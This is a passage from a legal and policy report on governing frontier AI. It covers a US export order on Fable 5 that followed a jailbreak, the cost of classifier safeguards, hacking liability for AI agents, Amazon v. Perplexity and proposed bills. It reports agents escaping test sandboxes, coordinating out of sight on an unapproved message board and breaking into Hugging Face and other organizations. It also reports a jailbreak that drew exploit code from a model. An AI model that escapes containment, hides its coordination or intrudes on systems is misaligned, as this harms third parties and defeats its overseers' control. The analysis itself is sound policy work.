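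Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order's legal basis was doubtful. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Users of Fable 5 never see its weights or source code.

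The government could reply that rivals can copy a model through distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But an engineer can also work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations expressly do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That theory could justify a rule on particular answers, but it fits badly with an order that covered two whole models.

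Legion Legaltech, a company affected by the shutdown, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts had little time to decide whether access is an export.

### The jailbreak and Anthropic's reply

Officials did not publish the evidence behind the order. Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere using the models, but he did not explain which uses he had in mind. The government also objected to Anthropic's behaviour, and a senior official claimed that the company's response to the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

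Loveless, an export lawyer, gave the order a better defence than the government did. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a quick and sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, since officials can stop the transfer first and judge the technical merits later. This is the usual argument for restricting first when the harm might be permanent. The argument depends on whether the jailbreak gave foreigners something they could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic denied that it did.

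Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account that was slightly less favorable to the company. It reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

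Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these results are right, the demonstration added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and denying Fable 5 to foreigners could not have kept the capability out of China. More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had already asked the government to lift the restrictions.

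However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and used flaws that proved easy to find, so the results cannot show what the same technique would have produced against harder software. On that question, the public must rely on Anthropic's assurance that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

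### How the order ended

The government relented in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5, the safer version, so for a few days that model remained barred to everyone even though selected users were allowed the more dangerous Mythos 5.

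On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It had also trained a new safeguard against Amazon's technique. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after losing it.

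Officials kept much of their influence after the White House lifted its export control on Anthropic. Anthropic was still coordinating with them over which further partners could use Mythos 5. OpenAI, which was under no export order, had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this the normal practice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". European officials were frustrated at having to wait for decisions in Washington that they had no part in.

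Anthropic wanted a statute that would let officials block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. The June order was legally binding but involved almost no public process, and the arrangement that replaced it relied largely on promises.

### Remote access to chips

In November 2026 BIS again addressed remote access, this time to chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips may be able to rent time on them in another country. An interim rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule defines "large" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in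 2022, provide that much.

BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting around the existing limits on physical shipments. BIS's authority is again uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and had supported a bill to give it the power it now claims. Congress has not passed that bill.

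The November rule may affect hosted models indirectly, though it does not put them on the export list. WilmerHale reads it as covering a data centre whose permitted customer then provides AI models to a Chinese company.

### What developers restrict themselves

Companies have restricted access to their models more often than governments have, and usually with finer distinctions. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners, and less than three months later it began selling a version with safeguards to everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company divided the next generation the same way. Fable 5.1 went on general sale in September, while Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners in fields such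 as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The public version depends heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Anthropic blocks plainly harmful requests, such as for a chain of working exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as to find vulnerabilities. It also blocks some requests that are probably innocent, as a "safety margin", so that a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may obtain only answers from this margin, which do little harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

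No developer claims that classifiers are perfect. Anthropic's new one blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Those attempts would also leave a trail of blocked requests. Anthropic therefore keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days and looks for patterns of misuse, so that it can close an account before an attack succeeds.

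A jailbreak that extracts a single minor flaw matters far less than a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. It has begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. The first criterion is the same as the marginal-risk test. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have used it to argue about how severe a jailbreak was.

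OpenAI adopted a similar division for GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, classifies Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's risk framework. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to offer defenders looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Limits on customers don't restrict a developer's own agents, such as those that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July.

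Vetting lets a company distinguish between users, which a filter on the text of requests cannot do. It also gives private firms a job that licensing offices used to do. Reddie argues that these firms have become gatekeepers for strategically important technology, with commercial incentives that may not match the public interest. A company can lose customers if it refuses too much and damage its reputation if it refuses too little. Applicants it turns away have no obvious place to appeal.

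### The cost to legitimate users

Most requests that a classifier blocks may come from honest people, because honest people send far more requests. Suppose customers send 10 million coding requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious ones and 1% of the rest. It will block 990 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but Anthropic acknowledges the effect. Many users complained that Fable 5's original safeguards were too broad, and the new classifier flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging.

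When Fable 5 blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which limits the harm from mistaken blocks. A programmer with an ordinary bug gets a somewhat worse answer, but a security tester loses more because she needs the ability that the classifier withholds. Customers also lose some privacy, since the 30-day retention rule applies to confidential work as well as suspicious requests. Anthropic says this policy hurts its relations with customers.

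The June order took Fable 5 away from every customer, including those with no interest in hacking, and gave businesses no time to prepare. Companies that had built the model into their products had to find every program that used it, switch to another model and check whether their contracts allowed the change. In the terms of the misuse-use tradeoff, u was 100% for Fable 5 while the order lasted, though users could fall back on other models. If weaker models could do everything shown in Amazon's demonstration, m was close to zero for that kind of misuse.

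### How long a restriction lasts

Restrictions on a closed model limit who can use a capability only until an open-weight model has it too. Anyone can then run the open model without a vetted account and can usually remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Researchers estimate how long this takes by comparing when closed and open models reach the same score.

| Estimate | What it compares | Delay |
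|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models with the best models | About 3 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open models with closed ones | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese models with the best American ones | 7 months on average since 2023, and between 4 and 14 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Its January estimate compares Chinese and American models, but it is also relevant to comparing open and closed models because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The October estimate also counts open models from American companies such as Meta, which probably explains part of why it is shorter. The UK institute, a government body that tests frontier models, based the range in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on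 outside data.

If open models trail the frontier by four to eight months, one would match Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between August and December of that year. That calculation could easily be wrong in either direction. The estimates describe general ability, but Mythos was unusually good at hacking, so an open model might match its average score and still be worse at hacking. Developers can also train a model to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. All three estimates predate Mythos, and an average over several years is a poor guide to what happens after a sudden jump.

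The measured delay also depends on the date from which researchers count. When a developer tests a model privately for months before announcing it, it has either used up part of its lead or has a longer lead than the public dates suggest, depending on how far its rivals have got. Restricting access may itself change the delay, since foreign laboratories that rely on distillation should progress more slowly if they cannot obtain a model's answers. This is an argument for limiting access, but it cannot be tested with the existing figures.

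An open-weight model with matching capabilities can still be harder to use. The largest ones need several expensive chips to run, which won't stop an intelligence service but may deter a teenager who can't rent the computing capacity. For easier tasks, no delay remains, since Kimi K2.7 could already produce the exploit that had alarmed officials in June.

However long the delay is, it directly helps only the defenders who receive a model early. A hospital outside the partner programmes has to rely on participating companies to fix the software it uses before someone finds the same flaws with an open model.

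## Does hacking law reach AI agents and their developers?

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR, a non-profit that studies AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of those agents carried out the attack. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), observes that no malicious person appears to have started the attack and that nobody seems to have directed the agents step by step during it.

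On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) mentions later cases, including agents that targeted an Australian government website containing health information and reports of attempted attacks on the US Department of Commerce.

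Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July attack would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. But the CFAA punishes people and companies that intentionally enter computers without authorization. As Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

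### Who gave the order

Hacking law applies as usual to a user who orders an AI agent to hack, as in the 2025 spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. The developer is much harder to convict as an accomplice. Just Security points out that a general-purpose model has many legitimate uses, which makes it hard to show that its developer intended unlawful use. Taylor Huddleston, the NanoCore programmer, admitted knowing that some of his buyers were criminals, but a company with millions of mostly honest customers has no reason to make a similar admission.

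Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out what a supplier charges other customers. She expects it to read public price lists, but it guesses a password and copies a confidential file. She never intended to enter the supplier's computer, so she probably has not committed a CFAA offence, unless she noticed what the agent was doing and let it continue. The developer did not intend the intrusion either and may not know that it happened.

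In a developer's own test, there is no customer to blame. The developer chose the model, the task and the computers, and could have stopped the test at any time. It therefore had far more control than the shop owner did, but it may not have intended to break in any more than the owner did.

| Situation | Who ran the agent | Who intended the intrusion | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
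| A user orders a hack | The user | The user | The user is guilty; the developer is guilty only if it knowingly and intentionally helped |
| A user orders something lawful and the agent hacks | The user | Nobody | Probably no offence |
| An agent hacks during a developer's test | The developer | Nobody, on the public accounts | Probably no offence |

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents did so in a dispute about shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can carry out tasks on websites. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, draws on the court's opinion to explain how it works:

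1. A customer asks the assistant to find, for example, a desk lamp on Amazon.
2. The browser, which runs on the customer's own computer, loads Amazon's page.
3. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers reply with instructions on how to navigate the site.
5. The assistant follows them in the browser.

Amazon's servers therefore communicate only with the customer's computer and never directly with Perplexity's.

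Before the browser's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025. In March 2026 the trial judge called the question close but granted a preliminary injunction. She thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity, regardless of what customers had allowed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

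On 4 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states lifted the injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (No. 26-1444). The decision turned on the word "access", which the court took to mean gaining entry. Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's, so the company had not entered directly. Amazon argued that Perplexity still directed what the assistant did in password-protected areas. The court replied that the customer entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The assistant could not be the intruder itself, because the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer and the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (opinion quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

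The court also relied on lenity, the rule that judges should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied in this civil suit because the same words define both the crime and the civil claim. If Perplexity had violated the statute, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the judges did not think Congress had meant to criminalise people who shop with an AI browser.

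The court had to distinguish the earlier ruling against Power Ventures, which had also kept using a website after a letter and a block. It reasoned that Power had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site, and that the earlier judges had focused on authorization and simply assumed access. If Perplexity had no access of its own, the court did not have to decide whether a customer's consent can outweigh a website's refusal. That question, which had made the new case interesting, remains largely unanswered.

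EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically right. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the trial court.

The judges limited the scope of their decision. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asked whether Amazon could now pursue customers instead. He also thought that a software provider might become the legally responsible party if it did more to help its users,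 though how much more is still unclear.

Because liability depends on a product's design, Perplexity might well lose if it ran the same assistant in a browser on its own servers and so connected to Amazon directly. Lawyers are advising companies to keep the user's device between their servers and other people's websites. This may reduce a developer's legal risk without making its agent less likely to misbehave, and it could make misbehaviour harder for the developer to notice or stop.

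The decision is less helpful to a developer that loses control of a test. If a tool's access counts as its user's, then the agents' access during a test counts as the developer's, because the developer is using them. The *Morris* court reasoned similarly in 1991 when it treated the worm's intrusions as its author's. A prosecutor could therefore reasonably argue that OpenAI "accessed" Hugging Face. Whether it did so intentionally is a harder question.

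### Why intent is hard to prove

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson of the news site CyberScoop that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the present statute. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had asked the agents to attack anyone, and prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made its access unauthorized. The blogger seldo adds, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, that nobody at OpenAI knew Hugging Face was involved until the attack was over. If that is right, OpenAI can hardly have intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

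The agents themselves did try to get in, and seldo describes an article in the legal publication Above the Law that looks for the necessary intent in the models. *Amazon v. Perplexity* makes this argument difficult, because a court that says a tool cannot access a computer under the Act is unlikely to say that the tool can supply the required intent.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, offers a better argument for prosecutors. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident could say it did not know what its agents might do. He thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, a company running the same kind of test knows what may happen.

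Kajunju is right that later accidents are harder to excuse, but knowing about a risk is different from intending the result. A car manufacturer knows that some of its customers will speed, but does not intend them to. The history of the Act also counts against his argument. In 1986 Congress changed the required state of mind for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to keep mistaken and careless access out of the criminal law. Kajunju's argument is much stronger if the company knows about an intrusion in progress. A manager who sees agents inside a stranger's network and lets them finish because the results are interesting has made a choice about that particular computer.

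### Where recklessness applies

Some lawyers think the Act already covers careless developers. Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that subsection (a)(5)(B) has a "built-in recklessness standard", so a company that deliberately disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks could be liable. The firm adds that victims might sue under subsection (g) on theories of recklessness or foreseeability.

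The statute's wording does not support this well. Under (a)(5)(B), the damage need only be reckless, but the entry must be intentional. A developer that recklessly lets its agents reach the internet has not intended the entry, and none of the three damage offences punishes reckless entry.

The damage offences would not, in any case, cover agents that only read or copied files. Subsection (g) does not avoid either problem, because it lets a victim sue only over a violation of the Act, and a developer's carelessness does not violate it.

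Ballard Spahr also relies on the executive order of June 2026, but an order about which cases to prioritise cannot supply the missing intent.

### Why a company answers for employees but not software

Ohm's comparison with an employee depends on vicarious liability. Because a corporation has no mind of its own, American courts generally hold it criminally responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. If 700 OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face to do well in a company exercise, prosecutors could have attributed their intentions to OpenAI.

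The law does not recognize intention in a computer program, so a court has no intention of the program's to attribute to a person. The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* the appeals court saw AI agents the same way.

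The strange result is that a company can escape criminal liability by giving a job to software, even though it would have been liable if employees had done the job in the same way. This does not by itself justify treating programs as employees in court, because vicarious liability developed for people, who can understand an instruction, disobey it and go to prison themselves. A legislature could write an equivalent rule for software, but it would have to decide which of a program's acts to attribute to the company that built it and which to the customer who used it.

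### Negligence and strict liability

A victim can sue a developer for negligence without proving that anyone had criminal intent. The victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused its loss. Repeated incidents make both easier to show, because a developer that has read about July's attack would struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that machines would do their tasks in ways nobody could anticipate, which would strain legal concepts such as foreseeability. A court could respond that it is enough for a company to be able to foresee that an agent might escape, even if it cannot foresee how.

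An invented example shows what reasonable care might require. A developer plans a test with a 2% chance that its agents will escape and cause $20 million of harm, so the expected harm is $400,000. Better isolation would cost $300,000 and reduce the chance to 0.2% and the expected harm to $40,000. Because it would prevent $360,000 of expected harm for $300,000, a court would probably find a developer careless for skipping it. OpenAI could argue that it did isolate its test and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. Expert witnesses would have to assess whether that was careful enough.

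Negligence law also leaves a gap, because in many states a plaintiff cannot recover purely financial losses without injury to a person or property. Much of the cost of a hack is staff time spent investigating it. The CFAA counts that cost as a loss, but a plaintiff may not be able to recover it through an ordinary negligence claim. Trespass to chattels, a tort that protects movable property and has been applied to computers, usually requires an intentional act, so it raises the same difficulty with intent.

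Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm whether or not it had been careful. In the example, if agents escape despite the better isolation, the developer owes nothing under negligence law but the full $20 million under strict liability, an average of $40,000 per test. It would therefore have to consider whether the test is worth running at all, as well as how carefully to run it. Developers also have known addresses and assets, and in Shavell's account liability needs both to be effective.

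Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, supports this approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, as courts already treat activities such as blasting with explosives. He also addresses disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 million, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is $100,000. Weil would award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, so that companies pay for the larger risk before a disaster happens.

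The July attack looks like the kind of case he has in mind, since the actual harm seems modest compared with what similar agents might do elsewhere. But to set punitive damages, a jury would have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe. That is as hard for a jury as for an official setting a limit on capabilities, and the jury has less time and expertise. Existing law may also not support the theory, because courts usually reserve this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities that remain dangerous even when done with care.

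### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close some of these gaps. Hawley had presented the idea the day before at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports his view that agents are products, and that people who make a product recklessly should pay for the harm it does. The bill would extend the CFAA to operators and developers, with a different test for each.

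| | CFAA today | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Liable for intentional unauthorized access, and for intentionally causing damage | Also liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
| Developer | The same rules as anyone else | Also liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, of the agent's hacking capabilities |
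| Enforcement | Federal prosecution and suits by victims | Also suits by the US and state attorneys general to block violations |

The rule for operators would fix the mismatch in (a)(5)(B), because an operator would not have to intend the entry. But MeriTalk's description, which the table follows, leaves unclear whose recklessness counts. An agent that "recklessly" causes damage would need a state of mind, which the courts have just refused to find in software. Hawley's own explanation makes more sense. He wrote in a newspaper article about his plans that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". On that reading, the shop owner would not be liable if she gave her agent an ordinary task, but she might be if it had guessed passwords before and she ran it again without changing anything.

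The developer's duty combines the two approaches to governing dual-use technology. It punishes conduct, a failure to take care, and a company may still, without asking permission, train, hold and sell a model that can hack. But whether the duty applies depends on what the agent can do. Suppose a company releases an agent without any safeguards against hacking. If the agent can only book restaurant tables, the company has done nothing wrong, but if it can break into a bank, the same omission may be a crime. The duty is therefore also a rule about a capability, by the test of keeping the act the same and changing the object.

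Under this design, a court would have to decide what counts as a hacking capability, rather than what a model is primarily for, which is the question that made laws on hacking tools fail. By Anthropic's account, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit behind June's export order, so almost every developer of a capable coding agent has reason to know that the agent can hack to some degree. A developer's liability would therefore depend almost entirely on what "reasonable safeguards" means.

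### Objections to the bill

Bailey doubted that changing the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. The objection has some force, since a special rule for AI agents would treat a company whose agent escapes differently from one whose conventional worm escapes, even though the victim might not notice any difference. A neutral rule would punish anyone who recklessly releases software that breaks into other people's computers. It would also cover Morris's worm, and perhaps some security researchers whom nobody wants to prosecute.

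A duty that depends on knowledge can discourage people from finding things out. A prosecutor would surely use OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra to prove what the company knew, while a developer that ran no tests would leave no such evidence. The words "had reason to know" reduce this problem, since a court could hold a company responsible for what a sensible test would have revealed. But they also allow a court to convict a developer for something it did not know, which is a low standard for a crime that can lead to prison. Murphy has said that the heads of large AI companies should face prison if they do not develop their products responsibly.

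"Reasonable" is a familiar word in negligence suits, where judges and juries can develop its meaning over many cases and a defendant who loses pays damages. A criminal law should give clearer warning than that word does, especially when the technology is new. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate hearing that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). If that is the best available method, a developer could argue that it is reasonable even when it fails. Developers that publish their models' parameters face another problem, since users can remove the safeguards. Unless courts excuse developers when others remove the safeguards, the duty could make publishing a capable model so risky that a conduct rule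 would start to work like a ban.

The rule for operators may also burden businesses that know little about the agents they use. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make the customer "solely responsible" for mistakes by the provider's AI. Such terms can shift costs between the two companies, but they would not stop a prosecutor from charging the developer or a third party from suing it. A small business could end up paying for a failure it could neither foresee nor prevent. The least-cost-avoider test would almost certainly make the developer pay for an accident during its own testing, but it is less clear who would pay for one caused by the shop owner's agent.

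Hawley thinks liability will make companies more careful about how they train their agents. This is plausible for firms with this much to lose, though it depends on whether investigators can tell whose agent was responsible. The bill would do little about a criminal who runs an open-weight model from a country that does not extradite its citizens.

### Charges, suits and other bills

The bill faces opposition in Hawley's own party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the administration's alternative, a "morally binding" pledge by AI companies, because the companies could stop feeling bound by it. The bill had been introduced, according to *AI firms should be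 held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), but had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November.

In early October, lawyers were still discussing criminal charges over the July attack as hypothetical, and no prosecution had become public, nor had any lawsuit by Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission may act sooner. Johnson's sources suggested that the commission could treat unauthorized hacks by agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, which would not require proof that anyone intended to hack. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, though Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

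Another bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could help a hacked company more than a new crime would, because the company could sue without waiting for prosecutors to bring charges. Senator Mark Warner introduced a further bill, the AI AGENT Act, on the day OpenAI made its disclosure, and cited the attack in support of it. Despite the similar name, its full title refers to access, gatekeepers and "nondiscriminatory transfer", which suggests that it has more to do with disputes like Amazon's than with hacking.

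### Agents designed to obey the law

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent intrusions without specifying how. Cullen O'Keefe had earlier argued that some safeguards belong in the model. *Law-Following AI* (2025), which he wrote with several colleagues, argues that developers should design agents that refuse to break the law even when their users order it, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. The agents would obey a broad set of existing laws, including the central parts of criminal and constitutional law. Older proposals of this kind relied on programmers to translate each law into code. Current models can read the law as written, which makes the idea more practical.

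The proposal addresses a danger that liability law largely misses. A person who plans a large crime usually needs help, and human helpers sometimes refuse or go to the police. Agents that obey every order would remove that obstacle, but law-following agents would restore it. They would also help honest users. The shop owner's agent, for example, would stop at the supplier's login page and report that the prices were not public.

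An agent that is not a legal person cannot violate the CFAA, so "obey the law" needs some interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could impose duties on agents directly without giving them a person's rights. A developer could also train its agents to avoid anything that would be a crime if a human did it. California's SB 1047 originally used a similar test to describe the autonomous conduct it was meant to prevent.

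The CFAA would be a difficult law for an agent to follow because it depends so much on authorization, which is often unclear. A penetration tester's agent has to determine whether the client has agreed to the test and which computers the agreement covers. If it refuses whenever it is unsure, it will be useless for much security work. But an agent that accepts every claim of authorization can be fooled, as Anthropic's model was in the 2025 spying campaign. Comet's assistant would have faced an even harder decision before using Amazon, since a trial judge and an appeals court later disagreed about whether that use was probably lawful.

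Training may not make models reliably obedient either. OpenAI attributed the July attack to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which suggests that the pressure to succeed was stronger than whatever restraint they had learned. Testers also cannot measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to, so developers sometimes have to weaken its restraint and rely on isolation and monitoring during the test.

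## How can the two approaches be combined for AI models?

How safely a developer can test a dangerous model depends on how well it isolates the test, monitors the agents and vets its staff. Rules that cover only the model don't address these precautions, and prosecution comes only after something has gone wrong. Several proposals therefore place continuing duties on the companies that build frontier models and leave misuse by others to criminal law. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed. The table compares it with four other designs.

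| Design | What triggers it | Who bears the duty | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating the company | Annual spending on AI research | Large developers | Company accounts, then internal procedures | A small firm builds a cheap but dangerous model |
| Private certification | The developer's choice to join | Developers that join | A certifier's finding that the developer took enough care | Careless developers stay out, or certifiers compete by being lenient |
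| FRONTIER Act | Training computation, then revenue and spending | Developers, in three tiers | Audits and incident reports; for an emergency order, a finding of catastrophic risk | Efficient models fall below the threshold, or auditors please their clients |
| Customer verification | A request for a listed dangerous function | The developer, which must check the customer | The customer's identity and permission for the work | Dishonest professionals, stolen accounts, open-weight copies |
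| Research safe harbour | Good-faith testing | Nobody; it removes a legal risk | The system owner's permission | Attackers pose as researchers |

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The threshold is only an example, and they leave open how strict the companies' duties should be. They base this approach on financial regulation. Drug regulators can approve each product separately because a pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory, but financial regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Frontier AI is more like banking, because attackers keep finding new ways to subvert a model that millions of people already use.

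Rules for a company can cover dangers that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an unvetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. The company might also own a highly capable agent without secret knowledge of pathogens and a much weaker model with it. Each might pass a test on its own, but the two could be dangerous together.

Spending is also easier to measure than training computation. Officials who count computation must decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Legislators could instead regulate models that show dangerous properties, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties.

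Spending is still only a rough guide to danger. A company that copies a frontier model through distillation could keep its spending well below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want entity-based rules to replace all others, and they note that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect certified developers from tort suits over their customers' misuse. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to steal from a pensioner, she could still sue him and the state could prosecute him, but she could not sue the developer for failing to stop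 him. Ball wants several certifiers to compete so that they try different methods, with safeguards to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

The offer attracts only developers that fear such suits, so one that expects courts to blame the fraudster has little reason to join. Shavell thought it generally best to use regulation and liability together, and the scheme gives up some of the benefit of doing so, because a victim cannot recover from a certified developer even if the certifier missed something obvious. But the protection covers only misuse by customers, so a developer would remain liable if its own agents escaped during a test.

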